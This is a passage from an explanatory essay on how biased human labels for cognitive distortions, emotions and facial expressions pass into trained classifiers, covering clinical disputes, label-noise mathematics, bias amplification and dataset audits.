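The two Therapist Q&A annotators then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Discussion can fix a misread sentence or a confusion between two definitions, but it could not establish whether a patient's husband really was avoiding her. No model that Shreevastava and Foltz trained on the finished labels scored an F1 above 0.30 at identifying the type.

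### One message from two different lives

In another invented example, a man from an ethnic minority who is looking for a flat writes in a therapy app: "The landlord will see my name and say it's gone. They all think people like us are trouble." The first sentence looks like fortune telling and the second like mind reading.

Suppose he has asked about twelve flats and heard that nine were already taken. A friend with a common English name rang about the same nine on the same days and got eight viewings. His expectation rests on better evidence than most people's beliefs about strangers. Under Shreevastava and Foltz's definition, "mind reading" is the wrong label because the thought has a basis in fact.

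Now suppose he has asked about twelve flats and got eleven viewings, one of them from this landlord. His fear goes back to a refusal in another town ten years ago. The fear is understandable, but he has almost no evidence about what this landlord thinks, so the label "mind reading" is correct.

When the same message reflects a different way of thinking in each of two cases, annotators who see only the message have to give it the same label in both. At least one of those labels is wrong, no matter how many annotators there are or how closely they agree.

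The label would be correct in both cases under Shickel and colleagues' reasoning about the unanswered text, because nobody can be certain what a landlord is thinking. But the same reasoning would make almost any plain statement that someone is prejudiced a distortion, and a writer could avoid the label by adding "I bet".

Even the man with the strong evidence has overstated it, because three of the twelve landlords didn't turn him away. An annotator could mark "they all" as overgeneralisation and leave his expectation about this landlord unlabelled, but only if the scheme allows labels for parts of a message and the annotator thinks to separate the two.

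Without the facts, annotators have to rely on their own sense of what is likely, and someone who has never lost a flat because of their name may find the man's expectation far-fetched. *Using cognitive therapy for PTSD* (Lawton, Thwaites and Warnock-Parkes, 2025) cites a UK study in which more than a third of respondents from ethnic minorities had experienced a racist assault, counting insults and property damage as well as physical attacks. The study found that 15.5% had experienced a racist physical attack. An annotator who thinks racism is rare could learn otherwise from these figures, but couldn't tell from them what this landlord will do.

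People also differ in how they interpret ambiguous events. *Biased cognition in East Asian and Western cultures* (Yiend, André and colleagues, 2019) compared 36 people in the UK with 39 in Hong Kong on tasks such as interpreting a story about a presentation that ends in applause and a question the speaker feels unable to answer. The Hong Kong residents were more positive on several measures. The samples were small and the participants weren't labelling anyone else's thoughts, but if people in different places usually interpret ambiguous events differently, annotators in those places may also disagree about when a negative interpretation becomes a distortion.

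### The dispute among therapists

Therapists were arguing over which thoughts to call distorted before the question arose for datasets. In *Validation of Minoritized Experiences* (Psychiatric Times, 2023), the psychologists Sloan and Cohen imagine a Black patient who has seen police kill people who look like them and now cannot go near police. A therapist who focuses purely on changing thoughts could call the patient's fear distorted and ask whether their own life had ever been threatened. Sloan and Cohen object that this dismisses a justified fear, and that encouraging the patient to spend time near police could be dangerous.

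Dale and Saunders (2018), in *Using Cognitive Behavioral Therapy to Assist Individuals Facing Oppression*, similarly criticise a standard CBT question, whether there is evidence for a belief. They argue that the question is dismissive and its premise may be false when a patient believes the world is dangerous and belongs to a group for whom it can be. Mad in America's *Can Individual Focus of CBT Harm Those Facing Systemic Discrimination?* reports a broader argument by the psychologists Ahuvia and Schleider that even culturally adapted CBT can do harm by focusing on the individual when the cause is social. They call for research that asks stigmatised patients about their experience of therapy. These criticisms rest mainly on clinical reasoning and examples and don't establish how often therapists misjudge a justified fear.

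Defenders of CBT mostly accept the examples and reply that good practice avoids the mistake. Andrew Beck (2019), in *Understanding Black and Minority Ethnic service user's experience of racism*, discusses a client with social anxiety who has recently suffered racism and expects others to judge them for their ethnicity. He advises the therapist and client to work out together how realistic that expectation is. They may find that the client has generalized from "some white people are hostile" to "most or all are", which treatment can target. He also warns therapists against playing down racism to protect their own belief that society is fair.

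Lawton and colleagues write that a white therapist should not try to convince a Black man that being stopped by police carries no threat, but should not assume a level of threat either. Instead, the therapist can survey people of the same background who haven't been through the same trauma. If they take the same precautions as the patient, the precautions are probably a normal response to their circumstances; otherwise, the patient's precautions may be partly due to the trauma.

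In Judith Beck's interview *Using CBT to Empower Black Patients* (2025), the therapist Janeé Steele describes Michelle, a patient who was the only person of colour at her workplace and believed that "Black people don't fit in". Steele chose not to ask for evidence for and against this belief, because the question might have invalidated Michelle's experience. They worked instead on a new belief, "Black people are valuable". *Race-Based Traumatic Stress*, from the US therapists' association ABCT, also defers to the patient on race. It tells clients that a therapist who invites them to talk about race is recognising them as the expert on their own racial experience.

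The critics also accept that some fears of discrimination are inaccurate. Sloan and Cohen describe a gay veteran who had to hide his sexuality in the military and now hides it from his doctors because he is afraid of losing his benefits. They consider his fear understandable given his past but mistaken about his present. So the two sides are fairly close on the principle, and differ more on how readily a therapist should test such a belief.

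Andrew Beck can ask the client, Lawton and colleagues can survey the client's peers, and Steele can help without deciding whether the belief is distorted. An annotator can't do any of these things, because they have only a message and a form that usually requires an answer. An extra option such as "depends on facts not given" would at least let the annotator record the problem, though a developer who wants clean labels may be tempted to drop those items.

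### What professional training changes

Training should reduce random errors, because experts know the definitions, have seen many examples and are less likely to confuse personalisation with labelling. The agreement figures loosely fit this. Sage and colleagues list a kappa of 0.53 for experts deciding whether messages between patients and therapists contained a distortion. My rough estimate for the Therapist Q&A annotators, whom Sage and colleagues class as non-experts, is 0.18.

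But the material matters at least as much, since non-experts labelling partly staged therapy videos reached 0.83. Experts also often disagree. In a study by Tauscher and colleagues, also of messages between clinicians and patients, human annotators agreed with one another at an F1 of 0.63 on whether any distortion was present, and a model scored 0.62.

Training also gives people the same definitions, textbook examples and habits for doubtful cases, so the errors that remain are more likely to be shared. Suppose novices get a yes-or-no distortion label wrong 30% of the time, at random. A majority of three is wrong on 21.6% of items, and a majority of fifteen on 5%. Now suppose training cuts random errors to 10%, but also teaches a rule that gives the wrong answer on 15% of items, such as treating every claim about other people's motives as mind reading. A majority of three experts is wrong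 on about 17% of items, which is better than three novices, but a majority of fifteen experts is still wrong on 15%, which is worse than fifteen novices. Real novices share biases too and wouldn't get down to 5%, so this example doesn't justify replacing clinicians with crowds.

Research on diagnosis suggests that clinicians share some errors about particular groups. *The Invisible Discrimination* (Iudici, Colombo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 33 studies, nearly all from the United States, of how mental health professionals judge patients from other cultural backgrounds. Several found that clinicians diagnosed schizophrenia too often in Black patients, in one study when the symptoms fitted manic depression better. Another found that clinicians were more likely to diagnose alcoholism in Black patients than in white patients with the same symptoms.

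Other studies in the review suggest that clinicians' norms affect their judgments. In one, clinicians rated Chinese clients as more depressed and inhibited than white clients, possibly because they mistook a quiet, cautious manner for a symptom. In another, clinicians took Hispanic patients' accents and pronunciation as signs of blunted emotion. Clinicians who learned the same idea of how open a healthy person should be would tend to agree on these judgments.

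Four of the 33 studies found no effect of the patient's background. Iudici and colleagues caution that written or filmed cases, which many of the studies used, leave out much of a real consultation. They also selected articles about professionals' biases, so the proportion that found one is weak evidence of how common bias is. A diagnosis is also a different judgement from a distortion label, although both require a clinician to decide whether someone's thinking is unusual.

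Training meant to correct a bias can also shift experts as a group in the opposite direction. Sanchez (2022), in *Therapists find it less appropriate to use cognitive change strategies*, reports an experiment by Ezawa and Strunk with 218 American and Canadian therapists, 84% of them white. Each therapist read the same four descriptions of depressed patients, paired with photographs of either four Black or four white people. Therapists considered strategies for changing thoughts more therapeutic for the white patients, and strategies for validating experience more therapeutic for the Black patients.

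Ezawa and Strunk suspect that the therapists worried about seeming to disbelieve Black patients. This caution is sensible when the thought is about racism. But if annotators were cautious in the same way, they might not label "I forgot one meeting, so I'm incompetent" as distorted when a Black patient wrote it, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn to miss distortions that treatment could help with. We can only guess whether labels would shift in this way, because the experiment measured choices of treatment.

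### Ratings of reasoning

People who score essays or explanations also need facts that aren't on the page. For example, an essay might argue, "The council should keep the 5 a.m. bus, because the bakery's first shift starts at six." A rater who knows that the town has no other transport at that hour will find the argument complete. A rater who doesn't know this will see a gap between the reason and the conclusion and take off a point.

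Raters usually work from a shared scoring guide, which can lead them to agree on the wrong label in disputed cases. If the guide ranks published statistics above personal experience, they will all mark down an essay that argues well from what happened to the writer's family. Similarly, raters who expect every step of a mathematical solution in writing will penalise a correct solution that skips the obvious ones.

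Raters can also share a simpler bias, severity. If one rater scores every essay exactly a point lower than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match, so a developer who checks exact agreement will notice. If a training course has made all the raters a point too harsh, neither correlation nor exact agreement will reveal it. The developer would need scores from raters trained elsewhere, or evidence of quality that doesn't come from raters.

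## How biased labels become a classifier's expectations

If every rater scores essays a point too low, a model trained on their scores will also score essays about a point too low. The effect of biased yes-or-no labels is harder to see, because annotators can call calm people angry or miss real anger, and they can make each mistake at different rates for different groups.

### From mislabelling rates to predictions

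In an invented example, a developer collects messages from two groups of writers, one using a standard dialect and the other a regional dialect that annotators often mistake for rudeness. Both groups are angry in 20% of their messages, and annotators miss 10% of the angry messages from each group. But they wrongly label 5% of the calm standard-dialect messages as angry, and 20% of the calm regional ones.

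Let η (eta) be the true probability that a message is angry, given its content. If 48 of every 100 messages like it come from angry writers, η is 0.48. For a group *g*, let *a_g* be the share of calm messages that annotators label as angry, and *b_g* the share of angry messages that they miss. A message can get the label "anger" because the writer is angry and the annotators notice, or because the writer is calm and the annotators misread the message. Adding the two probabilities gives

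$$\tilde{\eta}_g = (1 - b_g)\,\eta + a_g\,(1 - \eta)$$

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this formula for error rates that can vary by item. A model trained with the penalty −log *p* gets the lowest average penalty by predicting how often annotators label similar messages "anger". With enough data, it learns the label probability on the left of the formula, not η.

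Averaged over all messages, the labels show these rates of anger:

$$\text{standard: } 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 22\% \qquad \text{regional: } 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.20 \times 0.8 = 34\%$$

If the classifier predicts anger whenever the learned probability is above one half, solving the formula for η gives the true probability at which it switches:

$$\eta > \frac{0.5 - a_g}{1 - a_g - b_g}$$

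The classifier predicts anger when η exceeds 0.45 / 0.85, or about 0.53, for the standard dialect and 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43, for the regional one. It therefore predicts anger on weaker evidence when the writer uses the regional dialect. For a message with an η of 0.48, it gives anger a probability of 0.46 in the standard dialect and 0.54 in the regional one, so it labels only the regional message angry.

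Predicting "anger" for these regional messages is more likely wrong than right, since 52% of their writers are calm. But it scores better than predicting "calm" on a test set labeled by the same annotators, because they label 54% of these messages "anger".

The difference between the two groups' predictions is 0.15 × (1 − η). It is largest, at 15 percentage points, for people who are clearly calm, and disappears for people who are certainly angry. The yes-or-no answer changes only for messages near the cut-off. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) shows that, in general, unequal error rates leave the best decision on an item unchanged if the difference between them is small enough compared with how clear the item is.

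Annotators' mistakes do more damage when they are concentrated on one kind of message. Suppose annotators misread as angry 60% of the calm regional messages that contain a certain blunt phrase. The classifier will then learn a probability of anger of at least 0.6 for such messages, even if nobody who uses the phrase is ever angry.

### Errors that leave the decision unchanged

Random errors have a much milder effect. Suppose annotators flip each label with the same probability ρ (rho), whether the writer is angry or calm. The formula then becomes (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ, as in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015). With ρ at 0.2, a true probability η of 0.6 becomes 0.56 and one of 0.4 becomes 0.44. Both move towards one half without crossing it. Menon and colleagues show that the best yes-or-no decision stays the same even if ρ varies between items, as long as ρ is always below one half and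 each item's label is equally likely to be flipped in either direction.

The best cut-off can therefore be the same for two groups even when one group's labels are much noisier. If annotators flip 10% of standard-dialect labels and 30% of regional ones, the labelled anger rates are 26% and 38%, but the correct cut-off is still 0.5 for both groups. The 12-point gap is the same as the one between 22% and 34% in the earlier example, so a developer who only counts labels can't tell the two cases apart.

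This robustness depends on the cut-off being one half. Suppose a clinic flags patients at a predicted probability of 0.4 to catch more cases. A prediction of 0.4 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.38 if 10% of labels are flipped, and 0.25 if 30% are flipped. The group with noisier labels therefore gets more false alarms, even though its annotators did not favor anger over calm.

It also depends on the model, because the result concerns the best possible decision, which some methods don't reach even with unlimited data. Cannings and colleagues simulated two classes, one nine times as common as the other, and flipped 30% of the training labels at random. As the data grew, two common methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, came close to the lowest achievable error rate of 7%. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method that fits a bell curve to each class, did not.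 It is normally robust only when the classes are equally common, and emotion classes rarely are. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) extends the reassuring result to deep networks.

Checking the model for fairness doesn't necessarily reveal lopsided errors, if the check uses the same labels. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, consider a developer who adjusts a model until its error rates, measured against the biased labels, are equal across groups. Suppose that in both dialects the model predicts anger for 80% of messages labelled "anger" and 10% of the rest. Their formula then gives the share of truly calm messages that the model calls angry:

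$$\text{standard: } 0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 13.5\% \qquad \text{regional: } 0.20 \times 0.8 + 0.80 \times 0.1 = 24\%$$

The model passes the check, but calm regional writers are nearly twice as likely to be wrongly classified as angry. The derivation assumes that, given the label, the prediction doesn't depend on the writer's true emotion. This is only roughly true of real models, so these figures are approximate.

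### How a model recognises a group without being told

Developers often leave the writer's group out of the data to try to prevent this, but the dialect still indicates it. Suppose a message's wording makes it 90% likely that the writer belongs to the regional group, and that, given the wording, the group has no further bearing on whether the writer is angry. The false-anger rate for such messages is then 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.20, or 18.5%, and the cut-off is a true probability of about 0.44. Including the group in the data would have put the cut-off for regional writers at 0.43, so leaving it out makes almost no difference.

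Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested how much of a known bias passes from training labels to a model. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, altered the scores to favour men by controlled amounts, and trained models on the altered scores. The models' inputs did not include the applicant's gender and were mostly text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a document's content.

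A model trained to predict gender from the embeddings reached an AUC of 99.6%. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 50% is guessing.) After the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender with neutral versions, the AUC was still 81.2%.

In one analysis, the bias a model learns equals the bias in the labels multiplied by how strongly the inputs reveal group membership. That second factor was about 0.91, so the model learned nearly all of the labels' bias. When the bias in favor of men was largest, almost no women remained in the top 20% of applicants.

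The models also used gender when the scores were unaltered, this time favouring women by 0.67 points. Islev and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some qualities that mattered to the score and were more common among women, so the models used gender as a proxy for them. A model with more information about applicants' past performance showed virtually no such bias. So a model can rely on group membership even when its labels are fair, and this reliance does not prove that the annotators were biased.

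Faces and voices probably reveal group membership even more readily than text does, because age and sex are often apparent from either, and a voice also has an accent. Both are also harder to redact than text. For example, a developer can delete a name from a message and keep the rest, but can't hide a face without also hiding its expression.

### How a forced choice widens a gap

So far, the model's probabilities would average 22% and 34% for the two groups, the same as the labels. This is inheritance, where a model reproduces a bias at about the strength it has in the labels. Amplification means that the predictions differ between groups by more than the labels do.

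The simplest cause of amplification is requiring the model to choose one answer. Suppose annotators label a phrase "anger" 55% of the time when regional writers use it and 45% of the time when standard-dialect writers do. If dialect is the only feature that helps predict the label, the model matches the most labels by predicting "anger" for every regional writer and "no anger" for every standard-dialect writer. This turns a 10-point gap in the labels into a 100-point gap in the predictions.

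Most messages are clearer than that, so the overall effect is smaller. Suppose the messages in both groups fall into three kinds:

| Kind of message | Share of messages | True probability of anger | Prediction, standard dialect | Prediction, regional dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 70% | 0.02 | No anger | No anger |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 0.45 | No anger | Anger |
| Angry | 10% | 0.96 | Anger | Anger |

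Across these kinds of message, 20% are still truly angry in each dialect. With the earlier error rates, annotators again label 22% of standard-dialect messages and 34% of regional ones as angry, but the classifier predicts anger for 10% and 30%. The true gap between the dialects is zero, the gap in the labels is 12 points, and the gap in the predictions is 20 points.

A forced choice can also reduce a bias. If the messages gave no evidence of anger or its absence, the model would assign everyone their group's average, 0.22 or 0.34. Both are below one half, so it would predict "no anger" for everyone, which would remove the gap between the groups but make the classifier useless for finding anger.

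### Measuring amplification

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, propose a measure that compares the rates in the predictions with those in the labels:

$$\text{BiasAmp} = \frac{1}{|G|\,|T|} \sum_{g,\,t} s_{gt}\,\big(\hat{p}_{gt} - p_{gt}\big)$$

Here *p_gt* is the share of group *g* that has label *t* in the data, and *p̂_gt* is the share for which the model predicts that label. |*G*| is the number of groups and |*T*| is the number of labels. The sign *s_gt* is +1 if the label and the group occur together more often than they would by chance, and −1 otherwise. A positive result means amplification and a negative one means damping.

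In the three-kinds example, regional writers contribute 0.30 − 0.34 = −0.04, and standard-dialect writers contribute −(0.10 − 0.22) = +0.12. The average is 0.04, or 4 points. The gap grew by 8 points, but the measure is half that because it averages over two groups.

The measure is called "directional" because it separates the effect of a person's group on the predicted label from the effect of the label on the predicted group. An earlier measure had combined the two. In one set of photographs, the earlier measure showed a model strengthening the link between men and keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men, but too often guessed that a person near a keyboard was a man. For emotion classifiers, the effect of the group on the label is usually the one that matters.

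The measure treats the labels as correct. A model that reproduced the rates of 22% and 34% exactly would score zero even though the two groups are equally angry, so a score of zero doesn't mean the model is unbiased. The score can also change a lot when a developer retrains the same model from a different random start, so Wang and Russakovsky recommend reporting confidence intervals.

### What strengthens or damps amplification

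None of the experiments on amplification described here used emotion data, so they show mechanisms that could affect emotion classifiers and not how large the effects would be. (Researchers have also measured bias in trained emotion classifiers directly, as the next section describes.)

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, studied bias amplification without reference to groups, by comparing how often a model predicts a class with how often the class occurs. One of the two causes they found is that a classifier must choose a single class for each case. In their example, the measurements for two classes follow overlapping bell curves with averages half a standard deviation apart. If one class makes up 75% of cases, the most accurate classifier predicts it about 99% of the time, and any change that reduced this imbalance would also reduce accuracy. The same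 arithmetic applies within a group, so when the evidence is weak, a classifier can predict a label common in that group to the exclusion of all others.

The other cause is that training can give too much weight to weak clues when data is scarce. If many weak clues point to the same class, their excess weights add up, and the model predicts that class too often even if both classes are equally common. A dialect could plausibly contain dozens of such clues, each slightly associated with "anger".

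This second kind of amplification is avoidable. In a set of celebrity photographs labeled for attractiveness, 50.4% of the images belonged to the larger class, but a deep network predicted that class 7.7 percentage points too often. Leino and colleagues removed the influence of weak features, which cut the excess to 0.2 points and slightly raised accuracy.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used synthetic groups so that they could control the bias exactly. They divided images of objects and clothing into two classes, then inverted some of them, like photographic negatives. The inverted and normal images formed the two groups. Inverting more images from one class than from the other made the group a partial clue to the class. They found no amplification when the group carried no information about the class. Amplification generally increased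 with the bias in the data, until the group nearly determined the class and there was little room left to amplify.

Amplification was strongest in models that were too small, lowest in medium-sized models, and higher again in the largest ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small model has to rely on the feature that is easiest to detect, here inversion, while a large model can detect both the object and the inversion and may use the inversion to become more confident. The most accurate setting was not quite the best for limiting amplification, so tuning for accuracy alone may leave some avoidable bias.

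Beyond a certain point, more training data also reduced amplification. It was low with very little data too, probably because the model hadn't yet learned the link between group and class, so low amplification isn't a reason to trust a badly undertrained model.

The most relevant finding for emotion is that bias amplification depends on whether the group or the class is easier to recognise. Inversion, the group, was easier to recognise than the object, the class, and models amplified the bias most strongly early in training, before they had learned much about the objects. When the researchers swapped the two roles, models reduced the bias early in training. In another test, they blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group. Models reduced the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was clearly more visible than the class picture.

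A similar pattern appeared when Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in photographs and trained models to identify the objects around them. The effect of gender on the predicted objects went from about zero to slight damping. In emotion recognition, the group is often easier to recognise than the emotion. Most people can tell a speaker's approximate age from a few seconds of audio more reliably than whether the speaker is disappointed. If the results on inverted images also hold for emotion recognition, emotion classifiers are more likely to amplify bias than to damp it, though images of clothing are very different from speech.

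One study with real groups and human ratings found slight amplification. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, trained models to score short science answers by eighth-grade students in California. Human raters had given each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, and English learners received the top score less often than other students. The models widened that gap on all five questions by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, making it 3.4% to 9.0% larger than in the human scores.

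Wang and colleagues attribute the wider gap to a shortage of high-scoring answers by English learners, which means a model learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other students. It may then treat those students' style as part of being correct. Even among answers with the same score, a simple model could use text embeddings to distinguish the two groups, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83. The researchers trained on only 1% of the available training answers to imitate a small dataset, so a model with more data might amplify the gap less. The result also doesn't show how much of the original gap came from differences in knowledge and how much from raters marking down unfamiliar English.

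### When predictions become labels

Amplification can build up if a developer uses one model's predictions as training labels for the next. Suppose the developer of the dialect classifier uses the classifier's yes-or-no predictions to label half of the next dataset and has annotators label the rest as before. The combined labels show anger in 16% of standard-dialect messages and 32% of regional ones, so the next model trains on a gap of 16 points instead of 12.

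Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain the process with pictures of female healthcare workers in which nothing shows whether the person is a nurse or a doctor. If two thirds are nurses, the most accurate classifier labels everyone a nurse, and adding its labels to the next dataset raises the share of "nurses". A model that picked "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would keep the proportions stable, but it would be right about only 56% of individuals, compared with 67% for the classifier that always picks "nurse". Storing the probability instead of a single label would avoid having to choose between accuracy and stable proportions.

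They also derive a limit on how far a bias can grow. If each round adds *m* items with human labels and *k* with model labels, the limit is

$$\frac{m + k}{m} \times \delta$$

where δ (delta) is how far a model's predictions depart from the bias in its training data. If half of the new labels come from the model, the bias can grow to at most 2δ, and if 80% do, to 5δ. The limit assumes that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

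In their experiments, the outcome depended heavily on the task. In one dataset of small images, half the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of new labels, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Another dataset, imSitu, shows people doing various activities. For activities in which the labels described 60% to 80% of people as female, about 70% on average, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that figure had risen to 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. For activities with mostly male labels, predictions shifted toward "male".

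The experiments used real photographs with gender labels, but they simulated the loop. An emotion classifier that must predict from weak evidence may behave more like the imSitu model than the dog classifier, but the experiments did not test this.

The drift may not show up in accuracy. In the dog experiment, accuracy and bias both rose as the dataset grew. The protection Taori and Hashimoto describe is to add fresh human labels, which move the model back towards the rate at which human annotators assign the label. In the dialect example, that rate is 34% for regional writers, who are angry only 20% of the time.

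## What trained emotion classifiers have been shown to inherit

The dialect example assumed that both groups were angry in 20% of their messages. Researchers studying a real classifier have no such figure, so they need some other evidence of the true emotion before they can call its predictions biased. They also have to rule out other causes before they can attribute the bias to the labels. A classifier may do badly on a group because annotators mislabelled the group's examples, because the training data contained few of them, or because the group's members show emotion less openly.

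### Smiles on women and men

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, tested whether annotators are more likely to call a woman's face happy than a man's. They describe their study as the first to demonstrate the effect of systematic annotator bias in image data.

A dataset can contain more "happy" women than "happy" men without any bias in its labels, if the women in the photographs smile more. Chen and Joo therefore compared men and women who made the same facial movements. In the Facial Action Coding System, a happy face combines raised cheeks (unit 6) with raised lip corners (unit 12). By their definition, labels are unbiased if

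$$P(\text{happy} \mid \text{AU6}, \text{AU12}, \text{man}) = P(\text{happy} \mid \text{AU6}, \text{AU12}, \text{woman})$$

They detected the units with a program called OpenFace, and used a classifier to guess gender where a dataset didn't record it. Two of the datasets, KDEF and the Chicago Face Database (CFD), contain laboratory photographs. The other three, ExpW, RAF-DB and AffectNet, contain photographs from the web. People labelled part of AffectNet, and a neural network trained on their labels then labelled the rest. These are the shares of faces labelled "happy":

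| Dataset | Both units, men | Both units, women | Lip corners only, men | Lip corners only, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8% | 77.1% | too few | too few |
| CFD (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% | 38.3% | 48.7% |
| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% | 66.3% | 77.0% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% | 82.2% | 86.8% |
| AffectNet, human labels (web) | 77.8% | 86.0% | 60.8% | 72.5% |
| AffectNet, machine labels (web) | 90.7% | 93.4% | 81.1% | 87.3% |

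In every web dataset, women got the label "happy" more often than men with the same detected facial movements. The laboratory datasets showed no significant difference, which Chen and Joo attribute to experts vetting the images.

The laboratory results are weaker evidence than they look. Each of the 70 people in KDEF shows every emotion, so men and women are happy equally often by design. The laboratory datasets are also small. Among CFD faces with only the lip corners raised, women were labeled happy more often than men by 10.4 points, almost exactly the gap in ExpW. With so few photographs, the difference could be chance (p = 0.23), but it does not suggest that the gap is absent.

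For anger, the web labels were skewed toward men instead. Among RAF-DB faces with a lowered brow, annotators called 29.5% of the men and 6.1% of the women angry. This comparison is looser because it matched faces on one facial action unit at a time, so the men may also have looked angrier in other ways. OpenFace also detected lowered brows less accurately on men (85%) than on women (93%), so Chen and Joo had to use a different cut-off for each.

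### Why equal accuracy isn't enough

Chen and Joo checked OpenFace against expert coders on 24,600 images. It was right about 86% of the time on raised cheeks and 89% on raised lip corners, with almost no difference between men and women. They concluded that any remaining gap in the "happy" labels must come from the annotators.

That doesn't follow, because a real difference in smiling can survive an imperfect control. Suppose 50% of the women in a dataset are smiling and 35% of the men, and the detector is right 90% of the time about smiling and unsmiling faces of either gender. The share of detected smiles that are real is then

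$$\text{women: } \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 90\% \qquad \text{men: } \frac{0.35 \times 0.9}{0.35 \times 0.9 + 0.65 \times 0.1} \approx 83\%$$

Perfect annotators, who labeled every face that was really smiling "happy" and no others, would therefore give that label to 90% of the women and 83% of the men with detected smiles. This 7-point gap is the same as in the ExpW row above. Among faces without a detected smile, perfect annotators would still produce a gap of about 4 points, as the real annotators did in ExpW.

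The invented rates show only that measurement error could produce a gap of this size. But Chen and Joo cite an experiment in which observers judged women's faces to be happier than men's at the same intensity of smile. The annotators therefore probably did favour women somewhat, though the table may overstate by how much.

### The relabelling experiment

Chen and Joo then tested whether a model learns the gap. They trained a neural network on ExpW and tested it on CFD photographs, balanced so that 36.3% of the men and 36.3% of the women were happy. The network predicted "happy" for 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men, a gap of 0.057.

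Next they altered the ExpW labels. Within each combination of action units, they changed the labels of randomly chosen men from "unhappy" to "happy", and of randomly chosen women from "happy" to "unhappy", until both groups had the same rate of "happy" labels. A network trained on the altered data predicted "happy" for 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men, which cut the gap to 0.005.

But the second training set had a different mix of images as well as different labels, because Chen and Joo had rebalanced it so that each combination of gender and action units contributed 3,000 images. If women smiled more often in the original photographs, the first network could have learned to associate women with happiness even with perfect labels, and rebalancing alone would have weakened that association. Separating the two effects would have required a third network, trained on the rebalanced images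 with their original labels.

A separate test gives some indirect evidence of how that network would have done. Chen and Joo tried four existing methods aimed mainly at unbalanced data, and the best removed only about half of the gap. This suggests that the labels mattered, although none of the four methods was the same as rebalancing.

Chance may also have contributed. When Chen and Joo trained the ordinary network five times on random subsets of 20,000 images, the gap averaged 0.059 ± 0.035. They give only a single figure for the relabelled data. They also chose each network's cut-off to maximise accuracy on the test photographs, so the gaps might differ on new ones.

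AffectNet's machine-made labels provide another test of inheritance, with mixed results. The gap between women and men was smaller in the machine's labels than in the human ones where OpenFace detected raised lip corners (2.7 points against 8.2 with both action units present), but larger where it didn't (8.5 against 3.9 with neither present). Chen and Joo call the overall levels similar and conclude that the network inherited the bias.

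Some of the shrinkage is a ceiling effect, since the network labeled more than 90% of both men and women happy when both units were present. The gap shrinks less when measured in odds. In that row, a woman's odds of being labeled happy were about 1.75 times a man's in the human labels and 1.45 times in the network's.

The machine's "angry" labels look more like amplification. In all eight comparisons that Chen and Joo report, the gap between men and women was wider in the machine's labels than in the human labels. For lowered brows, the gap was 25.6 points in the machine's labels and 17.5 in the human labels. However, the machine and the people labelled different photographs, which could explain some of the difference.

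### Race and age in facial expression models

In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) tested one model trained on RAF-DB and one trained on AffectNet, two of the same web datasets. They ran both models on FairFace, a large collection of faces labeled for apparent race, and checked by eye which of the people the models had classified as angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were smiling. Among faces with these negative predictions, 23.4% of the white faces were smiling, compared with 33% of the Black faces and 37.7% of the Southeast Asian faces. The gap between white and Black faces was larger for neutral expressions, which made up 32.7% of the negative predictions for white faces and 51.2% for Black faces.

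These percentages are the share of each group's negative predictions in which the person was smiling. A group that smiles more in its photographs would have a higher percentage even if the models misread every group's smiles equally often. The audit therefore shows a worrying pattern but does not measure how often the models give a smiling Black person a negative prediction.

Khan and Stinson also wanted to test the training labels for the same bias, but only 4% of the images they sampled from the two datasets showed people with the darkest skin tones, which was too few. Chen and Joo had looked for racial differences in the "happy" labels of both datasets, again comparing faces with the same action units, and found no consistent pattern. They did not report the same test for "angry", where a stereotype would matter most.

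In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) used pictures of children to test five models trained on AffectNet, which contains mostly photographs of adults. On the largest set, 1,192 photographs of children aged two to eight, average accuracy was 60% for Black children, 61% for white children and 53% for South Asian children, though there were only ten South Asian children. The similar accuracy for Black and white children is compatible with Khan and Stinson's result, because a model can be wrong equally often about two groups and still err towards anger more often for one of them.

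The models had the most difficulty with open-mouthed faces, where their accuracy was 46%, compared with 69% on closed-mouthed ones. Part of that difference remained after the researchers allowed for the mix of emotions. When the models got an open-mouthed face wrong, they predicted surprise 65% of the time. Hallmen and colleagues suggest that the adults in the training photographs rarely dropped their jaws except in surprise. If so, the models would misread children even if the annotators had labelled every adult correctly, because they would have learned a link between open mouths and surprise that doesn't hold for them.

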